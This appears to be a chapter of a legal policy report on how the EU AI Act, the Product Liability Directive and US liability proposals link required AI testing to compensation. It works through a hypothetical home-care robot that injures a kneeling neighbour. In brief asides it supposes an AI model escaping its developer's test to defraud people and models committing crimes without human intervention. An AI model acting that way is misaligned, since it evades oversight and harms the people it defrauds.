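China's procedure is more predictable, because a developer can read the main pass marks before the review starts. The United States could do the same without copying the political content. A statute could list the kinds of capability the government tests and the results that would stop a release, while keeping the test questions secret so that developers could not train for them.

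Neither country's review would have helped the neighbour, because neither would have tested the robot with a kneeling visitor and a cup of hot tea. If the home-care robot talked to its owners through a generative model, its maker might have to register that part of it in China, and officials would then check the robot's answers about history and politics. In the United States, the NSA might examine the underlying model's hacking ability.

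## How does European law connect required testing with liability?

European Union law deals with testing and compensation in separate acts. The AI Act requires developers of certain AI systems to test them before release. The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for injuries that defective products cause, and its new version expressly covers software. In a lawsuit under the directive, the judge may have to presume that the product was defective if the developer skipped a required test. If the developer ran the test, the injured person can ask to see the records.

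### What the AI Act requires developers to test

The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as recognising faces, screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. An AI system can also be a safety component of a product with its own EU safety law, such as a medical device or a lift, or be such a product itself. It then counts as high-risk if that law requires an outside body to check the product.

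Under Article 9, the developer must identify the risks of normal use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", reduce them, and test the system before release. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Before it sees the results, the developer must therefore decide what to measure and how much failure to accept.

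Suppose the maker of the home-care robot sets a threshold of at most one day in 10,000 on which the robot hits a person, and wants 95% confidence that the robot meets it. By the formula for clean records, it needs 30,000 simulated days without a collision. The laboratory's 20,000 days would not be enough, and the maker could not relax the threshold after the test. But it could have chosen one day in 5,000 at the start, and then 20,000 days would have been enough. The act requires an appropriate threshold and an "acceptable" remaining risk but gives no figure for either.

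Harmonised standards are meant to set out the legal requirements in detail. European standards organisations write them at the European Commission's request, and the law presumes that a developer who follows a standard meets the requirements it covers. A developer may choose not to follow the standards, but must then show compliance another way.

The maker had a duty to consider misuse and could have foreseen that a care agency would raise the robot's speed, so it should have tested the robot at higher speeds or locked the setting.

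### Who checks the result

A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit, Article 43 of the act leaves this assessment to the developer, much as manufacturers of electric kettles assess their own products for the CE mark. Developers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission.

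| Kind of AI | Who checks it before release | Start of the duties |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit and most other listed uses | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems | The developer if it has fully applied the standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices, lifts or toys | Depends on the law for that product | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery, such as the home-care robot | Depends on the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
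| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The developer | 2 August 2025 |

A notified body's certificate can last five years for AI in products and four years for the listed uses. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, and the act defines one as a change that was not planned for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, the developer can avoid a new assessment by describing the expected changes in advance, much as the FDA allows for medical software.

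The home-care robot might not count as high-risk. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires an outside check for safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". The robot maker could argue that its software stopped learning before sale and so does not evolve. If a court agreed, the robot would probably not be high-risk, and no law would require the AI-specific test. The rest of this section assumes that the argument fails.

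### The delay to the high-risk duties

The dates in the table come from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect in late July. They delay the duties for listed uses by 16 months from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products by 12 months from 2 August 2027. Under the amendments, the AI Act also no longer applies directly to machinery, as was already the case for cars and aircraft. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

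The official reason for the delay is that the standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities and assessment bodies that the act relies on. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also describes technical standards as a major difficulty that helped drive the extension. A developer that needs a notified body to assess its system cannot comply if there isn't one. These gaps are a weaker reason for delaying Article 9, because a company can choose a threshold and run a test without waiting for a standard.

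The amendments also clarify an exemption for older designs. If a developer has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the duties start, it may keep selling that model without meeting the duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

Suppose a company first sells an AI device that guides blood draws in July 2028. It could sell identical devices in 2031 without doing the Article 9 test, although medical device law would still apply. If it redesigned the device in 2029 to make it safer, it would have to meet all the AI Act's requirements. The exemption spares companies from reworking products already on sale, but it also gives them a reason to release early and avoid changing the design.

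### General-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and to reduce the systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

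Article 55 does not require developers to meet a risk threshold, even one they choose themselves. The voluntary 2025 Code of Practice partly fills this gap. Signatories agree to define in advance the level of systemic risk they will accept, and to go ahead with a model only if its risks stay within that level. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Following the code helps a developer show that it complies with Article 55, but creates no legal presumption of compliance.

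The code also requires a company to decide who is responsible for systemic risk. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In a lawsuit, a document assigning these responsibilities could help show who received a worrying test result and who should have acted on it.

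The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, it can demand information, seek access to a model to evaluate it, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues". It does not approve models before release, so a developer can release a model based on its own evaluation and receive an order later.

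### What the Product Liability Directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) is the new Product Liability Directive. It covers products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. EU law normally applies such dates to each individual unit, so a robot sold in 2027 would fall under the new directive even if the maker had sold identical robots since 2025.

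The directive defines software as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or on its own. It does not cover free and open-source software that is developed or supplied non-commercially. The robot maker is liable for the whole robot, including the model inside it. The model company is also liable if its model made the robot defective.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users, any ability of the product to keep learning, relevant safety requirements, and any recall. A better later version does not by itself make the earlier one defective. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product through updates, the court can judge the product as it was when that control ended rather than on the day of sale.

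Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or loss of data that they do not use professionally. Compensation includes the resulting financial losses, such as wages lost because of a broken wrist. A claimant normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation usually ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

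### How test records become evidence

The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but she doesn't have to prove carelessness. Once she has shown enough to make her claim plausible, the directive requires the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as that is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to present complicated material in an understandable form.

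For an AI system, that evidence could include the scenarios in a simulated test, the threshold for passing, the failures and any comparison between versions. A developer that wrote "we have not tested unusual postures" in an internal email may have to show that email to a person its system injured. Some companies may respond by writing less down. The AI Act limits this by requiring developers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years, but only once that requirement applies.

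The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence it has to disclose;
- the product does not comply with a mandatory safety requirement that is meant to protect against the kind of harm that occurred;
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the harm is typical of such a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. If proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, as it can be with complex technology, the claimant need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely for the court to presume them. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

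Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that the directive does not define terms such as "obvious malfunction" and "excessive difficulty", and reports that Sweden reads the presumptions as reversing the burden of proof in practice. That reading somewhat overstates the presumption on complex technology, because the claimant must still show that a defect is likely. It is nearly right when a company has broken a safety requirement.

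### When a missing test creates a presumption

The presumption applies when the product does not comply with a requirement, and the wording of the AI Act supports treating an untested high-risk system as non-compliant. Article 8 requires high-risk *systems* to comply with a list of requirements, and one of them, in Article 9, is that developers test the systems. It would also be odd if the law treated an untested system as compliant. A developer might still argue that a skipped test is a fault in its own conduct and not in the product, and no court has decided the point.

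The requirement must also be meant to prevent the harm that occurred. Collision tests are meant to prevent injuries such as broken wrists, but failing to enter the robot in a public register would not help the neighbour's claim, because registration is not meant to prevent such injuries.

Article 55 would be much harder for her to use. If the model company skipped its evaluation, it broke a mandatory duty, but that duty concerns very large-scale risks, and a collision in one hall is not such a risk. Breaking the Code of Practice would not be enough either, because the code is voluntary, though the breach might help to show that the company had also broken Article 55.

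A court considers a passed test among other circumstances, but does not presume from it that the product is free of defects. A product can meet every written requirement and still be less safe than people are entitled to expect.

### The manufacturer's defences

The directive has a narrow defence for products that comply with the law. The manufacturer must prove that complying with the law caused the defect. For example, the maker of a care robot could use the defence if a law required every such robot to keep moving while it carried hot liquid, and that rule caused the burn. If the robot instead caused the burn because it failed to recognise a person who was kneeling, passing a test would not give the maker this defence, since no law required that flaw.

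Test records matter more for another defence, which applies if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted similar wording in the old directive. It held that the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the individual manufacturer knew. A company would therefore have to show that no test available to anyone could have revealed the defect, not just that its own test found nothing. Records help the developer if they show that it used the best known methods, but harm its case if they show that it saw the problem.

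The manufacturer is also judged by knowledge that emerges after the sale, for as long as it controls the product. If researchers published a way to detect the fault one year after the sale, and the manufacturer was still updating the robots, it could not rely on what people knew on the day it sold them.

Countries may restrict or drop this defence. Jones Day reports that Finland's draft law leaves it out, as Finnish law has long done, while Germany and Sweden propose to keep it. A developer could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany for the same undiscoverable fault.

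A manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from a software update within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. It is not liable for a product that never reached the market, such as one still in trials.

### When the care agency becomes a manufacturer

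Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as its manufacturer. The directive uses product safety law's definition of a substantial modification where there is one, so deciding whether a change requires new testing can also determine who is liable. If safety law has no definition, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger.

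The Machinery Regulation has its own definition, which broadly covers an unplanned change that creates a hazard or increases a risk and makes new protective measures necessary. Raising the robots' top speed might qualify. The agency could reply that the maker had left the setting open and should have expected someone to use it. The agency could also argue that it had placed the robots with its clients before raising the speed. If the agency won, the neighbour could still sue it for negligence under national law.

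### The neighbour's claim

Suppose the robot maker ran the required test and sold the robot in the EU in late 2028, after the new machinery requirements took effect. The neighbour can claim compensation for her burns and broken wrist even though she bought nothing. She produces her medical records and the client's account of the collision, which should be enough to make the claim plausible. The court then orders the maker and the model company to disclose their tests.

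According to the records, none of the 20,000 simulated days included a kneeling visitor, and the model company's update had slightly worsened recognition of unusual postures. Visitors kneel in halls to take off their boots, so the court would probably find that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A collision is typical of a robot that does not recognise people, so the court would presume that the defect caused her injuries.

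The maker's defences look weak. It would struggle to argue that the defect was undiscoverable, because adding a kneeling figure to the virtual flat needed no new science. If it authorised the update, it cannot avoid liability on the ground that the fault arose after the sale. Nor does the agency's decision to raise the speed reduce what the maker owes the victim, because the directive does not allow reductions for a third party's contribution.

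If the maker skipped the test and the neighbour proves it, the court presumes the defect. The maker could try to rebut the presumption by running the test late and showing that the robot recognises kneeling people, but this robot does not. The neighbour wins whether or not the maker ran the test, but she wins more quickly and cheaply if the maker skipped it.

The missing test would matter much more if nobody could explain the accident. Suppose the robot's memory was destroyed and the only remaining evidence was that it had turned towards her. If the maker had passed a good test, she would have to persuade the court either that there was an obvious malfunction, or that proof was excessively difficult and a defect was likely, and she might lose. If the maker had skipped the test, the court would presume the defect, and the maker would have to prove that the robot was safe.

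### What the delay does to the presumption

If the maker had sold the same robot in 2027 without an AI-specific test, the new requirements would not yet have applied, so the neighbour could not have used the missing test to establish a presumption of defect.

She could still rely on older EU machinery law, which already requires manufacturers to assess risks and to protect people from dangerous contact with moving parts. But to show that the robot broke such a general rule, she would need much the same evidence as to prove the defect itself. The other presumptions and the right to disclosure are also available from the start, so the delay removes her easiest route but leaves the harder ones open.

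The delay will affect claims for years after it ends. A robot sold in July 2028 can give rise to claims until July 2038. If it injures somebody in 2035, the maker can still argue that no AI-specific testing duty applied when it sold the robot, unless a later design change brought the robot under the new rules. Makers of AI devices that benefit from the exemption for older designs may be able to argue the same even for units sold in the 2030s.

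### National laws

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass. Only Hungary had done so by June, according to Jones Day. Ten others had published drafts: Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia, Lithuania, Croatia, the Netherlands, Denmark, Poland and Sweden. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but its government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

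Countries may not make their rules stricter or more lenient than the directive's unless it allows them to, but their draft laws still differ. Lithuania's draft leaves out the condition that psychological harm must be medically recognised. In the Netherlands, companies worry that existing safeguards will not protect their confidential information when a court orders disclosure.

An injured person can lose a great deal if her country is late in passing the law that implements a directive. She generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot invent a disclosure procedure that existing law rules out. The neighbour might then have to sue the state for passing the law too late, and recovering the cost of her broken wrist that way would be slow.

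### Harms that the directive leaves out

The directive does not cover the harm to a job applicant whom a biased model rejects, or to a customer whose AI agent buys the wrong shares. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses their own AI agents cause. The directive would not change that, because it does not cover purely financial loss. Companies cannot claim for their own losses, and nobody can claim for property used only for work. If the robot spilled tea on the neighbour's laptop, she could claim for it unless she used it only for her job.

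Victims of these harms have to rely on other laws, such as national negligence or anti-discrimination law. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault caused what the AI did. Breaking certain duties in the AI Act could have counted as that fault. The proposal would have covered claims against deployers as well as developers, and any kind of damage that national law already compensates.

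The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Industry groups had argued that companies already faced the AI Act and a stricter product liability law, and that a third set of rules would add cost and uncertainty. The proposal was also modest. It would not have created a right to compensation for financial loss in countries without one, and victims would still have had to show that somebody was at fault, which is hard when nobody can explain why a model did what it did.

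The main argument against the withdrawal is that people with the least access to evidence lost the most. The neighbour can rely on the disclosure rules and presumptions in the Product Liability Directive, but the rejected applicant's chance of seeing the model's test records depends on the country she lives in. Companies operating across the EU also face 27 sets of negligence rules, so the withdrawal did not clearly make the law simpler for business. The case for some replacement is therefore strong for discrimination and financial loss, and much weaker for physical injury.

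Some members of the European Parliament want to revive the withdrawn liability rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that build and use a system. Recent incidents with AI agents, some of them during testing, have intensified the debate. But *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagree about whether to bring the rules back. A Green member argued that if a phone charger explodes in someone's house, "we never call it innovative". The comparison misses the gap, because product liability law already covers exploding chargers. Only the Commission can propose a new law, though Parliament can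 ask it to.

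## How far should passing a required test protect a developer from lawsuits?

Suppose the maker of the home-care robot sold it in the United States after it had passed every test that the law required. The neighbour with the broken wrist still wants her $200,000. A legislature could give the pass any of four effects on her claim:

1. It has no effect. If the maker is strictly liable for collisions, it pays however carefully it tested.
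2. It counts as evidence of care. The court weighs it with everything else, and the neighbour can answer that a reasonable firm would also have tested the robot with a kneeling visitor.
3. It moves the case from strict liability to negligence, as in Scherer's proposed act, so she must prove carelessness.
4. It gives the maker immunity. She loses even if she can prove that the maker was careless.

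US courts normally treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of care but not conclusive proof, because they regard most regulations as minimum standards. EU product law is similar, and offers a full defence only where obeying the law caused the defect. A legislature could instead create a rebuttable presumption, under which the court assumes that a certified developer took reasonable care until the injured person proves otherwise.

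### How each rule changes what a developer tests

Suppose a developer has passed the basic test the law requires. A further test would cost $0.5 million and cut the chance of a $100 million harm from 2% to 1%. That would reduce the expected harm from $2 million to $1 million, so the test is worth twice what it costs. Whether the developer runs it depends on the liability rule.

| Rule | Expected cost without the further test | Expected cost with it | Does the developer run it? |
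|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $2 million | $1.5 million | Yes |
| Negligence | $2 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
| Immunity after the basic test | Nothing | $0.5 million | No |

Under negligence, a court can compare the test's $0.5 million cost with the $1 million of expected harm and find that skipping it was unreasonable. A developer that ran the test owes nothing for the harms that still happen.

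The table assumes that victims always sue and that a careless developer pays for the whole harm. But half of these harms would have happened even if the developer had run the further test. If a court could tell which ones, a developer that skipped the test would owe $1 million on average, which is still enough to make the test worth running.

A negligence claim also depends on someone in court knowing about the missing test. If only the developer's engineers have thought of it, the victims' lawyers may never raise it. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to run the test anyway, so Scherer's return to negligence has a drawback too, though a much smaller one than immunity does.

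Supporters of immunity can reply that the regulator should add the further test to the required ones. That works only if the regulator knows about the test, and a developer with immunity would save $0.5 million by not mentioning it.

### What happened with medical products

Under the US doctrine of preemption, federal law displaces conflicting state law, including the state law under which most injured people sue. The Supreme Court has applied the doctrine very differently from one medical product to another, although the FDA had allowed all of them onto the market.

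In 1996 a doctor treating Charles Riegel for a blocked artery inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter above the pressure limit on its label. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency surgery. The device had received premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding device review. A 1976 federal law forbids states to set requirements for medical devices that differ from the federal ones or add to them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a verdict against the approved design would impose such a requirement, and blocked the claims. Patients can still sue if the company broke the FDA's rules, for example by departing from the approved design.

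Lora Lohr's pacemaker, also made by Medtronic, failed in 1990. The FDA had cleared it through a less demanding review, which checked only that it was substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court applied the same federal law but let her claims go ahead, largely because the FDA had never decided that the design was safe.

Sharkey (2024) argues in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* that such rulings depend heavily on how stringent the agency's review was, as well as on the statute's wording. The FDA spent an average of about 1,200 hours on each full approval and about 20 on each lighter clearance.

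The depth of review matters because a jury in a design case has to weigh a product's risks against its benefits. If expert officials have already done that with good data, a second decision by jurors who have seen one injury adds less and may be worse. But if the officials only compared the product with an older one, the jury may be the first to weigh its risks and benefits.

Even full approval can involve a shallow review. The FDA approved Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire connecting a defibrillator to the heart, as a supplement to an earlier approval, without new clinical trials. The wires broke too often, and Medtronic stopped selling them in 2007. A federal court then dismissed many patients' claims because of *Riegel*. An AI law could repeat this mistake if it gave every update the protection that the original model received for passing a full test.

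The review of new drugs is at least as demanding as the review of devices but has not protected drug companies in the same way. Diana Levine lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan and the drug reached an artery. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but a jury found that the label did not warn strongly enough against this method of injection. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. The 1976 law on devices does not apply to drugs, and Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA. There was also no clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning.

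Two years later, the Court blocked similar claims against makers of generic drugs, because they must copy the original company's label and could not have changed it themselves. As a result, a patient's right to sue may depend on whether the pharmacist supplied the original drug or a generic.

Most AI developers are in Wyeth's position, since they can correct a fault without anyone's permission. A developer would have a better argument for protection if the regulator barred it from changing the approved model and then took months to approve a repair. The federal reviews of 2026 are unlikely to block any claims, because they are voluntary and do not end in a finding that a model is safe.

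*Riegel* does not protect most medical AI either. Sharkey counts 692 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by October 2023, the great majority through lighter forms of review. She expects the agency to rely less on review before sale as it lets companies plan changes in advance, and thinks this should leave ample room for lawsuits.

### What lawsuits can reveal

A drug trial may involve 3,000 patients, but millions of people may take the drug after approval, including many whose illnesses or other medicines were not represented in the trial. Sharkey argues that AI systems, too, are used in situations that did not arise in testing. An injured person has a strong reason to find out what went wrong, and a court can make the company hand over its records. Regulators can then use the information from the lawsuit. In her view, this information matters most while a technology is new and nobody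 yet knows which rules to write.

She proposes that an agency's approval of a product should block claims that only ask a court to repeat the agency's weighing of risks and benefits. The court would let a claim go ahead if it rests on evidence of a risk that the agency never weighed, either when it approved the product or afterwards.

The neighbour's claim would probably survive. None of the 20,000 simulated days the regulator reviewed included a kneeling visitor, so it had no evidence about how the robot behaves around one. The result would be different if the laboratory had reported one collision with a kneeling visitor in every 50,000 days, and the regulator had accepted that risk because the robot prevented many more falls. The neighbour would then be asking the court to redo the regulator's decision.

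This rule gives the developer a reason to report problems. Suppose its engineers discover the problem with kneeling visitors a year after release. If they tell the regulator and it allows the robot to stay in use, the developer is protected against later claims over that risk, but it has no such protection if they keep quiet. Complete immunity would protect the developer whether or not they reported the problem.

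The hard part is deciding how narrowly to define a risk. The robot maker would argue that the regulator had weighed the risk of "collisions with visitors", which includes visitors who are kneeling. If risks are defined that broadly, almost any accident would fall under one the regulator had weighed. A developer might also list hundreds of unlikely dangers in its application to protect itself from liability for all of them. A statute could prevent both problems by treating a risk as weighed only if the regulator had test results on it and gave written reasons for accepting it.

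The law should also specify what happens if a developer hides a test result. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that patients could not sue a company under state law for deceiving the FDA, reasoning that policing such fraud was the FDA's job. An AI statute could avoid this problem by withdrawing protection from any developer that withheld relevant results.

Lawsuits reveal risks slowly and incompletely, because they begin after somebody is hurt and many end in confidential settlements. Good incident reporting would find many faults sooner, and Sharkey herself wants regulators to put more effort into monitoring products after release. But incident reports usually come from the company, whereas a plaintiff has an interest in proving the company wrong.

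### Predictability and hindsight

Developers have serious reasons to want more certainty about liability. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that if the US relies on lawsuits, judges and juries without expertise will write the first real standards for AI development. What those standards cover will depend on which accidents happen to reach court. Juries also award very different sums for similar injuries. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care centres and towns unable to afford or even get insurance.

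The Court in *Riegel* also argued that a jury sees the patient a design injured but not the patients it helped. If the 300 home-care robots prevent 30 falls a year and injure three visitors, the jury will meet one injured visitor and none of the clients who avoided a fall. It may conclude that the robot should have been slower, even if slower robots would lead to more falls.

People also judge risks differently once they know what happened. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some participants whether a city should take extra precautions against a flood, and three quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify them. They told other participants that the flood had happened, and a majority of that group thought the city had been negligent. A developer that made a sensible decision about a 1% risk may therefore lose in court.

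These arguments support limiting what a jury decides more than they support abolishing the claim. The law could have a judge decide whether the regulator weighed a risk. The Supreme Court did something similar in a 2019 case about drug labels, when it held that judges, not juries, decide whether federal law blocks a claim. A dated test record also helps guard against hindsight, because it shows what the developer knew when it released the product.

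A sensible rule would give a pass more weight the more closely the regulator had examined the hazard that caused the injury. If nobody had tested for that hazard, the pass would be ordinary evidence, and weak evidence in the neighbour's case. If an independent laboratory had tested the version in use for it, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, but the neighbour could try to prove otherwise. Her claim over the design would fail only if the regulator had the relevant results and had decided to accept the risk.

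This is less predictable than immunity, because a developer cannot know what evidence will turn up later. But the developer can reduce that uncertainty by testing more, and immunity would remove its reason to do so.

If passing a test blocks a lawsuit, the injured person bears the loss from a risk that officials accepted for everyone's benefit. US vaccine law addresses this by paying victims from a special fund while broadly protecting manufacturers from lawsuits. Ball cites estimates that 85% of the money paid through that programme reaches victims, compared with about half in ordinary injury lawsuits.

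### Ball's private certification and California's SB 813

Ball proposes a voluntary scheme in which a government commission would license private organisations to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that obtained a certificate would in return get complete protection from injury and property claims arising from someone else's misuse of its model. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

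The plan would not affect other claims. If a model escaped from its developer's own test and began defrauding people, Ball thinks the developer should probably be liable. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply. He does not intend the plan for robots, which he thinks existing law handles reasonably well, so it would not protect the maker of the home-care robot. The company that supplied the robot's model could get a certificate, but it would not cover the neighbour's complaint, which is about an update that worsened recognition rather than about misuse.

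Ball's best argument compares AI models with electricity and telephone networks. A power company may be liable if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but nobody sues it because a criminal used electricity. Courts usually ask whether a harm was foreseeable, and almost any human wrongdoing is a foreseeable use of general intelligence. Lawyers also tend to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up that used models from Anthropic and Alibaba. If a company had used Manus to hurt somebody, Anthropic would have been the easiest target in an American court, however little it had contributed.

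The comparison with electricity is weaker where a developer can control misuse. A power company cannot tell what its customers are doing with the current, but a developer can train a model to refuse to help with a cyberattack and can watch for attempts. Suppose the $100 million harm in the example above is a fraud that customers commit with the model, and the further test would show how to prevent it. The protection Ball proposes would remove the developer's financial reason to run that test, unless the private certifier required it. Skipping a useful test is careless, but a court might well decide it was not grossly negligent.

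Certifiers would also compete for customers, so developers might choose the most lenient. Ball answers that the government could take away a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. This gives developers a reason to avoid a certifier with a bad reputation. But if most large developers used the same certifier, officials might hesitate to take away its licence, because that would expose all those developers to lawsuits.

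An earlier version of Ball's proposal, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, would have protected certified developers from all injury claims in the state. He argued that liability can make companies less open, because a developer that discovers a rare and expensive danger may avoid publicising it so that it can later tell a court that nobody could have foreseen the harm. One reader replied that developers need a reason to achieve good results as well as follow good procedures, because no list of requirements can cover every risk. Another doubted that any existing AI safety assessment was good enough to support a certificate.

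Ball's later paper includes softer options that meet some of these objections. The protection could apply only to harm below a limit, such as $500 million of property damage, or a certificate could create a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. In the example, the $100 million harm falls below the limit, so the developer would still be protected. Under the presumption, victims could win by showing that a reasonable developer would have run the further test.

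California's 2025 bill, SB 813, follows the same general plan of voluntary certification by private bodies. An early version would have protected certified developers from claims for personal injury and property damage, including claims that did not involve misuse by customers. Legislators have since reworked the bill, so the early text is not a reliable guide to how much a certificate would protect a developer in a California court. In any version, the most important detail is whether an injured person can overcome the protection by proving that the developer was careless.

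### The Illinois bill that offered immunity

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced as SB 3444 in February, went further than Ball's plan in some ways. Under the bill, a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. In return, it would have to publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model, and follow the protocol until release.

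A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acts without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill would therefore have protected a developer whose model ran out of control, while Ball's plan would not. Oddly, a careless developer could also have been liable for an attack that seriously injured 99 people but not for one that seriously injured 100.

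The bill did not require a model to pass any test. The protocol had to summarise the developer's tests and its thresholds for critical risk, but the developer could choose both. A developer with a suitable protocol could also have qualified by accepting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. However, releasing a model after a terrible result might have counted as reckless.

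The best argument for the bill is that it covered the harms that liability does least to prevent, since no developer could pay for the worst catastrophes. The bill would also have encouraged developers to publish their methods and accept federal testing. OpenAI testified in favour of it, arguing that the bill's approach would reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. But the largest developers could easily pay $1 billion in damages, so the bill would have removed a real incentive to prevent harm in many of the cases it covered.

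Legal scholars sharply criticized the Illinois bill. In Munis (2026), *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law does not usually require proof of intent or recklessness when a company does something highly dangerous. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get nearly total protection for meeting a very weak requirement. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

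OpenAI then withdrew its support for the immunity. In written testimony in May, the company said that it did "not support the liability safe harbor" and had backed the bill for other reasons, including progress towards national standards. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* notes that the sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI". SB 3444 never left committee. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) lists its return to the Senate's assignments committee on 22 May as the last action.

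OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, the audit law that Illinois passed instead. Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* expressly preserves people's existing rights and remedies, so a developer that passes every yearly audit can still be sued. The law does not give victims a new right to sue over violations. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties against a developer for skipping an audit or breaking its own safety framework. Those penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anyone injured by a model in Illinois must still rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law, and the audit may help either side.

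## Who pays when several parties contributed to the harm or the developer cannot pay?

An injured person can often sue more than one company. The neighbour could blame the model company for its update, the robot maker for never testing the robot with a kneeling visitor, and the care agency for raising its speed. Courts divide responsibility mainly according to what each party could have foreseen and what it could have prevented.

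### A deployer goes beyond what was tested

The robot maker could have foreseen that an agency would raise the robot's speed, and it could have locked the setting. In a negligence claim, a court would probably blame both firms, and would blame the agency more if the maker had clearly warned it. Under strict product liability, the maker might still be liable, because a product usually has to be reasonably safe in foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. The agency only used the robot, so a claim against it would normally require proof of carelessness.

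The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that would create a federal right to sue over AI products, would keep the rule on foreseeable misuse. It would also make a deployer liable as if it were the developer when the deployer causes harm by intentionally misusing a product.

An American jury has divided the blame in a similar case. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend. Tesla had designed the software mainly for motorways, and the plaintiffs argued that it should have prevented drivers from using it on other roads.

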